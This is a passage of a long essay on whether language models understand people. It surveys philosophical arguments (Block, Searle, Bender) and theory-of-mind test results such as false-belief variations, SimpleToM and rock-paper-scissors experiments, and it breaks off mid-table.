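*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, makes the classic objection to a behavioural standard by describing an imaginary machine. A huge team of programmers writes out every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour. To make the machine's replies convincing, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the visitor replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences. It could console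 Maya as well as Aunt Bertha could, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly only by copying each one's moves against the other.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that something about the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept if the machine has a sensible answer to everything. A better reply is that nobody could build it. Even if only two words would be sensible at each point in a 2,000-word conversation, there would be 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10⁶⁰², while the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block doesn't need the machine to be practical, because he is attacking a definition, and a conceivable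 counterexample is enough. But a real language model can't store a reply to every possible conversation, so if it responds sensibly to almost anything people write, it must work out many of its replies.

It might still work them out in a shallow way. Block describes how Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, ranked keywords. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got a question about their father. The program had only two hundred lines of code, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Such tricks usually fail when someone tries to expose them. Good behaviour in a pleasant chat is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and strong evidence requires long, varied and hostile tests.

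People meet the behavioural standard unevenly. Those who read others well meet it easily, even if they care little about them. Van Dijk and colleagues note that someone may be excellent at logic but bad at recognising what others intend, and that nobody concludes from everyday mistakes that people can't think. Keller and Eisenmann similarly criticise researchers who treat any failure on a modified test as proof that a model has no theory of mind.

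### A working model of beliefs and desires

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to do arithmetic when he was actually responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Both *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* and Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) use him as a warning about AI. The usual lesson is that he didn't understand arithmetic, but he was remarkably good at reading a person. He probably didn't understand the trainer either, at least in the usual sense. He may have learned only that a certain movement meant to stop, without any idea that the trainer expected a particular number or wanted him to succeed.

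The horse lacked a causal model of people, which represents how their beliefs and desires together lead to what they do. As with Sally and her marble, neither beliefs nor desires are enough alone to predict an action. In an old philosophical example that Block retells, a man who wants an ice cream will take the cone in front of him only if he thinks it is ice cream and not axle grease, and only if he has no stronger reason to refuse, such as not wanting to owe anyone a favour. A system that links each desire directly to one action will therefore often be wrong about what people do.

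A good model of people also works in both directions. Reasoning forward, if Maya wants Tom to stay but believes that he has made up his mind, she will probably stop arguing. Reasoning backward, Tom starts with her message and asks which beliefs and desires would have produced it. Researchers often describe this backward step with Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

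The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that before Tom reads the message, he is 70% sure that Maya still wants him to stay. He thinks she would write something this curt 40% of the time if she wanted him to stay, and 10% of the time if she no longer cared whether he did. After he reads it, he should be 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.03), or about 90%, sure. Tom doesn't calculate this, but if he understands her, his confidence should change in roughly this way.

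The main argument for this standard is the dredged harbour example, where a table of past tides fails but a model of the cause still works. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) thinks that a machine should be able to explain why people act as well as predict what they will do. A program that only extrapolates a pedestrian's path can't explain the pedestrian's actions. He expects the difference to matter most in rare situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) likewise requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to its target and supports good predictions. He thinks that current systems often have such a model, but that it falls short of scientific understanding because it connects different facts only weakly.

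To test whether a model meets this standard, researchers can change one belief or desire in a story and keep the rest the same. If Maya now thinks that Tom is still undecided, the model should predict that she will keep arguing. Its answers about a character should also together describe a person who could exist. Chen and colleagues describe a system that learned from taxi routes and predicted them well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. A language model could likewise give answers about Maya that are each plausible but that no single state of mind would explain. A test from Yale checks for coherence, abstractness and consistency of this kind. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa called the world models of current language models "lacking", though newer models have since replaced the ones he was discussing.

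The main objection is that this standard is too intellectual. Tom's stomach drops before he has reasoned about anything, and people often give poor explanations of appropriate reactions. Still, most adults can say what Maya would have done if things had been different, and they can do the same for strangers. A swindler may be better at this than her best friend, because his plan fails if he gets her beliefs wrong.

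### The right process inside

Block's programmers could also have put the answers to all those "what if" questions on the tape. Since no set of answers can rule out his machine, he concludes that understanding depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and the only way to establish how is to look inside the system.

It is much less clear what researchers should look for. Block suggests that the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps connected with learning and with abstract principles of problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more. But he doesn't require a system to work like a human. He imagines Martians who trade with people, enjoy their films and contribute to their journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out certain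 processes, such as looking up a stored reply, and leaves many others open.

In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the common sceptical argument that AI is an alien intelligence that works through non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. Both points may be right, but neither shows that models don't understand. In their earlier paper, Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether it would still make sense to call enormous systems of correlations "shortcuts" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. They thought this might count as a new kind of understanding.

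Keller and Eisenmann give an example of evidence from inside a model. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model first worked out "Texas" and then went from Texas to Austin, although it could have memorised the answer. To show something similar about Maya, researchers would need to find a pattern of activity inside the model that represents her hurt or what she believes. They would then change the pattern and see whether the model's advice to Tom changed as it should. Studies of how models use earlier parts of a story to track characters' beliefs have begun to do this.

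The second step is essential because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who constantly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands gravity. The methods for looking inside models still work only for some prompts and abilities, so a failure to find the right process doesn't show that it isn't there.

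The most awkward objection to this standard is that nobody has applied it to people. We assume that other people's inner processes are the right kind because their brains are like our own. Researchers still disagree about whether the brain has structures specialised for theory of mind, and Cuzzolin doubts that neuroscience can yet tell engineers much about how to build one. Block considered what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine, and thought the question was like asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" His dismissal is fair, since there is good evidence that people don't look up whole conversations as his machine does. But that evidence doesn't give researchers a human process to compare a model with.

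### A connection to what the words are about

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him messages in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to copy out, and passes back replies that make sense. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything either.

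A common answer is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. *Does AI understand the world* observes that no single neuron in a brain understands machine learning, but the system of all the neurons may. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Both sides then mostly repeat their intuitions. People considering the example also have to imagine a man with a book, but a rulebook good enough for any conversation would be far more complicated than anything they can picture.

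The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem more usefully by comparing a system that only has symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads the learner to more Chinese, never to the things the words describe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this alongside Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus. Two people, each alone on an island, exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts it and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It can manage small talk, but when the islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it doesn't know what to suggest because it has never encountered the things the words describe.

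Bender's view has not softened much. Fair Observer's *Outside The Box* quotes her as saying that people imagine a mind behind the text, but "the understanding is all on our end". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued, as van Dijk and colleagues report, that someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next. He sees language as part of a life that people share. When Tom answers Maya's question about trains, he knows that she is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes. If they disagree, they can look at the timetable. A bare language model does none of this, although Shanahan allows that talk of belief makes more sense once a system has tools, cameras or a body.

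One reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and that these relations reflect the world. Van Dijk and colleagues cite work in which models' internal representations of colours were arranged in a way that matched human perception. The reply seems stronger for social concepts such as shame, or hurt like Maya's, because people often write about their causes and consequences. The octopus also had only one pair of islanders to learn from, whereas current models have read a great deal about bears and will give sensible advice about dealing with one.

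Another reply is that text itself provides the connection. People today can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they learned the name through a chain of speakers going back to people who had. Chen and colleagues explain how some philosophers extend this account to language models, which learned the name from the same community. This is plausible for Napoleon but harder to judge for feelings, since most people who write about grief expect their readers to have felt it.

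The case for models is stronger with social cues, because a written message can itself be a social event. Tom received Maya's message as text, just as a model would, whereas a sentence about a bear only describes the bear. A model that talks with people every day is in contact with part of the social world, even if it misses their faces and voices. The evidence that would satisfy this standard depends on which connection people demand. If an indirect link through other people's writing is enough, models already have it. If they need to perceive things and act on them, a model with a camera and tools comes closer. People meet this stricter requirement for bread and rain but not for ancient Rome, and historians still understand some Romans rather well.

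### Feeling it, or caring about it

Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. Turner says the mother is pointing to experiences her daughter hasn't had. Similarly, it seems plausible that nobody can fully understand someone's grief without knowing what grief is like. This is the best argument that understanding requires feeling, and it applies far more to understanding people than to understanding falling objects. Caring is a separate requirement, although people who feel for someone usually care about them too. The argument from missing motives relies on both feeling and caring.

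The main objection to requiring feeling is that it may confuse how people learn something with what they learn. Perhaps people can only build a good model of love by being in love. Even so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the understanding might lie in the model rather than the experience. If so, a system that built the same model in another way would also understand love.

Masley goes further and argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, they depend on what Block calls access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once, rather than on phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be someone. He thinks current models can have access consciousness. He compares the word "understand" to "lift". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody minds saying that a forklift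 does. He also warns that people can come to harm if they believe an AI cares about them, so he clearly doesn't think that understanding implies caring.

*Six misconceptions about large language models*, published a month earlier, seems to take the opposite view. It denies that models have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness. But it grants them functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across different tasks, and Masley doesn't claim that models have experiences. Much of the disagreement is about whether functional understanding should be called "understanding". The two may disagree more substantially about whether a model's beliefs form a single consistent set, which researchers can at least investigate.

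Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience in a machine, so at present no evidence could satisfy anyone who says understanding requires it. Caring is easier to study because it ought to affect what a system does when kindness requires giving something up. People do seem to look for caring when they want comfort. Chen and colleagues mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which sympathetic words lose their value once people find out that a machine produced them. The words convey the same reading of the person as before, so a lack of accuracy probably doesn't explain the loss.

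Many people fail this standard too. A young doctor can understand a dying patient's fear without having faced death, and a swindler can recognize a widow's grief without caring about her. But there is some truth in the claim that "you can't understand unless you've been through it". People who say this probably mean one kind of understanding, which only shared experience gives.

### A man who hides his shame

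A single case illustrates how the standards differ. A man asks a language model to help him tell his sister that he can't come to her fortieth birthday party. He blames work, then the trains, and mentions in passing that he is at home on weekdays now. He wants the message to make him sound busy. The model writes a short, warm note that doesn't mention work and offers to phone her on Sunday. A researcher later shows the model the conversation and asks what was going on. It answers that the man has probably lost his job and is hiding it because he is ashamed. Suppose this is exactly right.

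By the behavioural standard, the model understood him if it typically gives answers like this one. One correct answer is weak evidence, because people who give several excuses are often hiding something, and shame is a reasonable guess. The researcher could change the story so that the man is secretly planning to surprise his sister at the party. He would still give bad excuses, but a model that understood him would no longer mention shame.

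To find out whether a language model has a causal model of shame, the researcher could ask what the man would do if he learned that his sister already knew about the job. He might come after all, since he would have nothing left to hide, or he might stay away because he couldn't bear to face her. A language model that has a causal model of shame should be able to describe both possibilities and say what they depend on, such as whether he expects her to pity him, while one that has only learned to associate excuses with shame may not.

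Two models could pass all these tests using different internal processes. One might represent the man's fear of what his sister will think and use that representation to write the note. The other might match his messages to a very similar letter in an advice column and adapt the reply. Someone who thinks understanding requires the right process would probably credit only the first with understanding him, even if both wrote the same note.

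Searle and Bender would say that neither understood him, because neither has connected the word "shame" to anything outside language. Someone who thinks text can provide that connection would disagree, and might add that the model was dealing directly with this particular man. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same state. If it seems right that the therapist understands only the first Alex, then understanding depends on history as well as ability. By the same reasoning, if the researcher had invented the man and his messages, the model's answer would have been just as clever, but there would have been nobody for it to understand.

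There is no good evidence that the model felt anything like his shame, and its tactful note doesn't show that it cared what happened to him. Anyone who requires feeling or concern would say that it didn't understand him, or at least that nobody has shown that it did. But a loan shark who read the same messages would know what shame feels like and could work out everything the model did, and he might use that knowledge to sell the man an expensive loan. The man's brother, who loves him, might believe the story about the trains.

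## Tests with stories about other people's minds

Most tests of whether a model can work out what people are thinking use very short stories. In a typical one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The tester asks the model to finish the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" and checks which word it chooses, or how much probability it gives to "popcorn" and to "chocolate". Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents task. In the other common kind, the unexpected-transfer task, somebody moves an object while another person is away, as Anne does with Sally's marble.

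One right answer shows very little, since a model could get it by repeating the last snack the story mentioned. Testers also ask what is really in the bag, and they swap the popcorn and the chocolate to check that the model doesn't favour one of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that a system could pass false-belief tasks without any theory of mind by presuming that the protagonist will make a mistake, so testers also need some stories in which the character is right.

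*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints scores from a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with reasoning training, got 100% of the questions about false beliefs right but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which lacks that training, got 38.5% and 80.5%. Given its low score on true beliefs, o1-preview had more likely learned to answer as if the questions were tricks than to track what the characters believed. Its false-belief score alone would have suggested that it tracked beliefs perfectly.

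### High scores and small changes

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. In his 2024 published version, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes that performance as comparable to six-year-olds'. According to Keller and Eisenmann, an assistant who didn't know what Kosinski expected to find wrote forty new tasks for the study. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen those exact stories in training.

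Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details in stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In one, a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is made of clear plastic, so Sam can see what is inside and the label shouldn't matter. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. But when the story continued "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the model gave popcorn a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. Together, these answers imply that Sam thought she had found chocolate but was delighted because she loved popcorn. Ullman also found that typing two spaces instead of one before a sentence was enough to change the second answer to chocolate.

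Another of his changes doesn't depend on what anyone sees. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Mark then leaves too, and both men come back. The question is where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark put it in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he would think it was in the basket.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's objection that Ullman had chosen two of the forty tasks and built eight true-belief stories from them. The objection is fair if the question is how often the model fails, but Ullman was asking what kind of method it uses. He compares the model to a machine that answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average these results and say that the machine has mastered 99% of multiplication, because someone who knows how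 to multiply doesn't fail in that way.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues then applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time when the containers were transparent. Guessing between two answers would have given about 50%, so the label was misleading the models. The stress test also included questions about people's intentions and a task based on animated shapes, according to *ToMChallenges* (2023).

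*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of models and people from this period. The researchers gave GPT models, Meta's LLaMA2 and 1,907 people the same tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did as well or better on irony and hints, according to the summary in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* It fell short only on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it, such as a guest who calls the curtains hideous, unaware that the host sewed them.

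LLaMA2, a weaker model, beat people only on the faux pas test. Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that this advantage was illusory. LLaMA2 probably tended to assume that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said, which is the right answer in a faux pas. GPT-4 scored lower even though it was better at inferring what the speaker knew, because it wouldn't commit to a conclusion that the story didn't state outright.

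### Fruit in a room and films at a festival

All of these tests compare a model's answers with people's, and a model might match people without having any general idea of how minds work. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test for that general idea. They treat a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to make predictions. It should also be abstract, giving matching answers in situations that differ only on the surface, and consistent, so that reasoning from a mental state to an action agrees with reasoning from the action back to the mental state.

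In their first imaginary world, Jason stands in the corner of a room with a closed box next to him and a covered basket in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what is in each one, and he likes apples, oranges or both. There are nine arrangements of fruit, nine sets of beliefs and three sets of desires, which makes 243 cases. For each case, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probability it gave each container. Since Jason can't see the fruit, its real location should not affect the answer.

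The second world is a film festival in a foreign country, where the character doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two, and he again has beliefs and preferences. Every case with fruit has an exact counterpart with films.

Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. If he believes the nearby box has only oranges and the basket across the room has apples, he should walk to the basket. If he thought the box had some apples too, he should open it instead. In the matching case, he likes action films and dislikes romances. If he believes the film starting in 5 minutes is a romance and the later one is an action film, he should wait. If he thought the first film mixed the two genres, he should see that one. Anyone who predicts these choices by weighing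 what Jason wants against the effort or time it takes to get it will treat the two cases alike.

GPT-4o did well within each world. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a set of rules meant to model human judgement, and with simpler versions that ignore beliefs, desires or costs. The full set fitted best in both worlds, though less well for the films. But GPT-4o's predictions in one world did not closely match its predictions in the other. The correlation was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The researchers also told GPT-4o what Jason had done and asked it to infer his beliefs, his desires or both. Its inferences about his beliefs matched fairly well across the two worlds (0.78), but those about his desires hardly matched (0.18). When it inferred both together, the correlation was 0.39.

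These numbers may not be as bad as they look. The far option is right only if Jason thinks that the near one has nothing he likes and the far one has something he likes, which is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. The near option is right in the other 23, or about 85%, so the correlation for actions depends heavily on those 4. The two worlds are also least alike in those 4 cases. Fifty steps is not far to walk for an apple, but an extra 85 minutes is a long wait for a film, and some people would watch the romance instead.

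The figure for desires has a similar problem. If Jason opens a box that he thinks contains both fruits, he might like apples, oranges or both, and anyone guessing has to rely on what people usually like. Most people like both fruits, but plenty of people enjoy action films and dislike romances, so someone with an excellent theory of mind could give different answers in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human participants, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch people would share. The low figure therefore doesn't clearly support the argument from missing motives, even though desires are what a system without drives should find hardest.

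Their consistency test is harder to dismiss because it compares GPT-4o's answers only with one another. The strict version uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's predictions imply about the beliefs or desires behind an action, then compares the result with the model's direct answer. The lenient version checks whether the beliefs or desires GPT-4o inferred would lead to the action, according to its own predictions. Many different answers would pass, and what people usually like doesn't matter. In both worlds, GPT-4o failed the strict version and fell short of a perfect score on the lenient one.

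GPT-4o's failure in this study is weak evidence about later models. The researchers tested a May 2024 version in November of that year, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do about as badly, but even models of similar age can differ greatly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to give others a belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored 32 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

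### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

Newer models can handle most of Ullman's changes. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all with reasoning switched on, on new stories written on the same principles. On five of the seven kinds of change, the models earned full or half marks on every question but one. All four correctly answered, for example, that a shoe enthusiast won't be fooled by a "nike shoes" label on a see-through box of toys. Claude did noticeably worse with its reasoning switched off. Nearly all the models failed on the other two kinds of change, one that puts the object in transparent containers and one that puts it on top of things rather than inside them.

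Models show a different weakness when a test doesn't mention beliefs at all. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote the stories in *SimpleToM* with the help of language models and kept only the 1,147 that three human checkers all judged valid. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it and walks to the supermarket till. A model must then answer three separate questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would get 50% on each. A later version of the study includes GPT-5.

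| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always answer correctly that Mary is unaware of the mould, but they often predict that she will behave as though she had seen it. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning gave safety as the neighbour's main concern, since the toolbox contained a dangerous animal, and the model predicted a call to animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour saw only a woman with a heavy toolbox.

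The question about what is reasonable is a little ambiguous. Buying mouldy chips is a bad idea in one sense, whatever the buyer knows, and scores as low as 15% suggest that the models consistently answered in this sense. But Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation. The wording also can't explain why the models had trouble predicting what Mary will do.

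Reminding a model of its own answer about what Mary knows helps a lot. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.9% of the predictions and 84.1% of the judgements right. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.8% on predictions, but only to 42.2% on judgements. The models could evidently use Mary's belief once they were given it, but they often didn't infer it unprompted. Making that kind of inference is most of what Tom needs to do when he reads Maya's message, since nobody will ask him, "Does she believe that you've already decided?"

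Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied how much of this gap can be closed in three small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly identified what the character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the latter figure to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model such an example without any training worked nearly as well for predictions (66.0%), but made its judgements worse, from 26.2% to 14.0%. This looks more like picking up a hint about which kind of answer to give than grasping Mary's point of view. Saxena and colleagues say that such gains don't prove that the model had the knowledge all along.

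Other tests are about beliefs that change. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) had language models write conversations in which somebody learns something halfway through. For instance, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The six models tested could usually say what the character believes now. They were much worse at saying what the character had believed before, and larger models had the same trouble. This matters because people's past actions make sense only in light of what they believed at the time. If Maya bought theatre tickets for the weekend on Monday and heard about Tom's trip on Wednesday, a model that keeps track only of what she knows now will fail to explain why she bought them, or will wrongly attribute the purchase to spite.

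The problem may lie more in memory than in reasoning about other minds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people also give recent information too much weight, and that their new beliefs interfere with old ones. The models tested were also fairly old and mostly small, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 were among the better ones. A newer model that can reread the conversation and take notes might not have the problem.

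### Why models fail

These failures could mean that the models have no theory of mind, as Ullman thought in 2023 and as Muchovej and colleagues think about GPT-4o. The models could also fail because they have too little knowledge of bags and boxes. Pi and colleagues tested this second explanation by spelling out one missing step at a time in the transparent-container stories. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label, and is delighted. The model has to identify which of the two she loves eating.

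GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so it didn't seem to be confused about what "transparent" means. Adding that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. To check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect, they also tried saying that Anna recognised what the label said, which gave only 27%, and that she visualised the contents, which gave 56%.

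This neat experiment only partly excuses the model. Saying that Anna recognised the ice cream is almost the same as saying that she knows it is there. GPT-4 could infer her tastes once the story had more or less given it that belief, but the test was meant to find out whether it could infer the belief itself. Inferring what someone knows from what they see is also a large part of theory of mind, and it isn't obvious that it should count as knowledge of the physical world instead.

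De Haan and colleagues give a related explanation for the two kinds of change that newer models still fail on. People picture the room and notice at once that a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view, but a language model has to work this out from the words. They may be right, though the wording of their own story is also partly responsible. In Ullman's version with the cat, John comes home and looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues say only that Adu comes back, enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away, and then ask where he will look for the flower. He might well glance first at the place where he left it, so it seems harsh to give a model no marks for that answer.

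Scores also depend on how researchers collect the answers. On the *SimpleToM* questions about reasonableness, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% in Gu and colleagues' study but 26.2% in Saxena and colleagues' study, which compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer. Because the same model can score so differently on the same stories, a ten-point difference between two models in different studies means very little.

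Ullman, Pi and colleagues, and de Haan and colleagues didn't test people on the altered stories, so their results lack a human comparison. Ullman relies instead on research showing that children understand early on that people know what they can see. Most adults would surely get the story about the clear plastic bag right, but the one about the flower on the suitcase is less certain. People make mistakes even on ordinary items. On *ToMBench* (2024), a broad set of newly written questions about mental states, they averaged 86.1% and GPT-4 75.3%, so a perfect score might not be humanlike. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether human biases are part of what makes theory of mind useful to us. If a model's own knowledge never affected its judgements about Mary, those judgements would be good, but the model would be a poor stand-in for the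 people who have to guess what she will do.

Another explanation, which fits much of the recent evidence, is that a model may be able to reason about beliefs but do it unreliably. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning switched off, that Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it and then reads "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes there are shoes in the box. When asked why, it revised its answer on the grounds that Jake had packed the toys himself. The effect of reminders on the *SimpleToM* stories is also consistent with this explanation. But reminders helped GPT-4o's judgements much less, and even with worked examples, Saxena and colleagues' small models stayed poor at beliefs that change, so unreliability isn't the only problem.

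### Why models pass

Passing a test is also ambiguous evidence, because the test and its answers may have been in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. The story of Sally and Anne has been in textbooks since the 1980s, and developers train models on much of the web. Keller and Eisenmann mention contamination as a criticism of Strachan and colleagues' results, because many of the tests in that study came from earlier publications.

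Writing new stories solves only part of the problem, because a story about a flower and a suitcase can use new words and still have the same plot as the one about Sally's marble. On *ToMBench*, GPT-4 did better than people on the false-belief questions but worse overall, and *ToMBench* suggests that this is because false-belief stories nearly always go the same way. Kosinski's forty new tasks guard against a model that has memorised the old ones, but a model that has learned how such stories usually go could still pass them.

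Knowing the formula can also cause mistakes. When Claude got the flower on the suitcase wrong, its reasoning summary described the story as "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer. GPT-3.5 may have done the same when it answered that Mark would look for the cat in the basket. Models can now learn the altered stories too. Ullman worried that future models would learn from his changes once he published them, and apologised to other researchers in a footnote. The models that passed most of de Haan and colleagues' new stories may have learned those patterns from Ullman's paper or from the many papers that discuss it.

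Still, contamination can't explain all of the models' success. Models that had only memorised stories would fail when the names, objects and wording change, and GPT-5 and its contemporaries mostly don't. A pattern that works for any names, any objects and most of the ways people come to know things is hard to distinguish from knowing how beliefs work. Children presumably learn about beliefs from a limited number of cases too.

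The *SimpleToM* results suggest that the models tested hadn't reached that point. They predicted behaviour much better in stories about health products than in most of the others, and Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training had made them more sensitive to medical topics. Someone who understood why Mary pays for the chips would also understand why a patient buys a useless cream, because the reason is the same. A model that can predict what the patient will do but not what Mary will do has probably learned something narrower, perhaps several habits that each work for one kind of story.

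## Games and tasks in which the model must act on its reading of others

Tom could explain Maya's message perfectly to a friend and still send her the wrong reply. To reply well, he has to work out what she believes without being prompted, and weigh what she seems to want against what he wants. His reply will also change what she thinks, whereas a test story stays the same whatever the model answers.

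A model that does well at these games and tasks has learned more than how test stories usually go, but it may have found a different shortcut. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can choose paper because it won the last ten rounds, without considering what the opponent is thinking, so it matters how a model wins as well as whether it does.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Psychologists who test people can usually measure only predictions, because someone who is sure that her opponent will play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a language model will act on its predictions in this way.

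Their demonstration is very simple. A model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers also ask the model to predict the opponent's next move. They measure how well it plays by its regret, which is the average gap between the best possible score and the model's own:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (rₜ* − rₜ)

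Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's score in round t, and rₜ* is what the best player would have scored. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best player scores 1 every round. A player who picks moves at random averages 0 and so has a regret of 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
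| Llama 2 70B, assistant | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple program that counts moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

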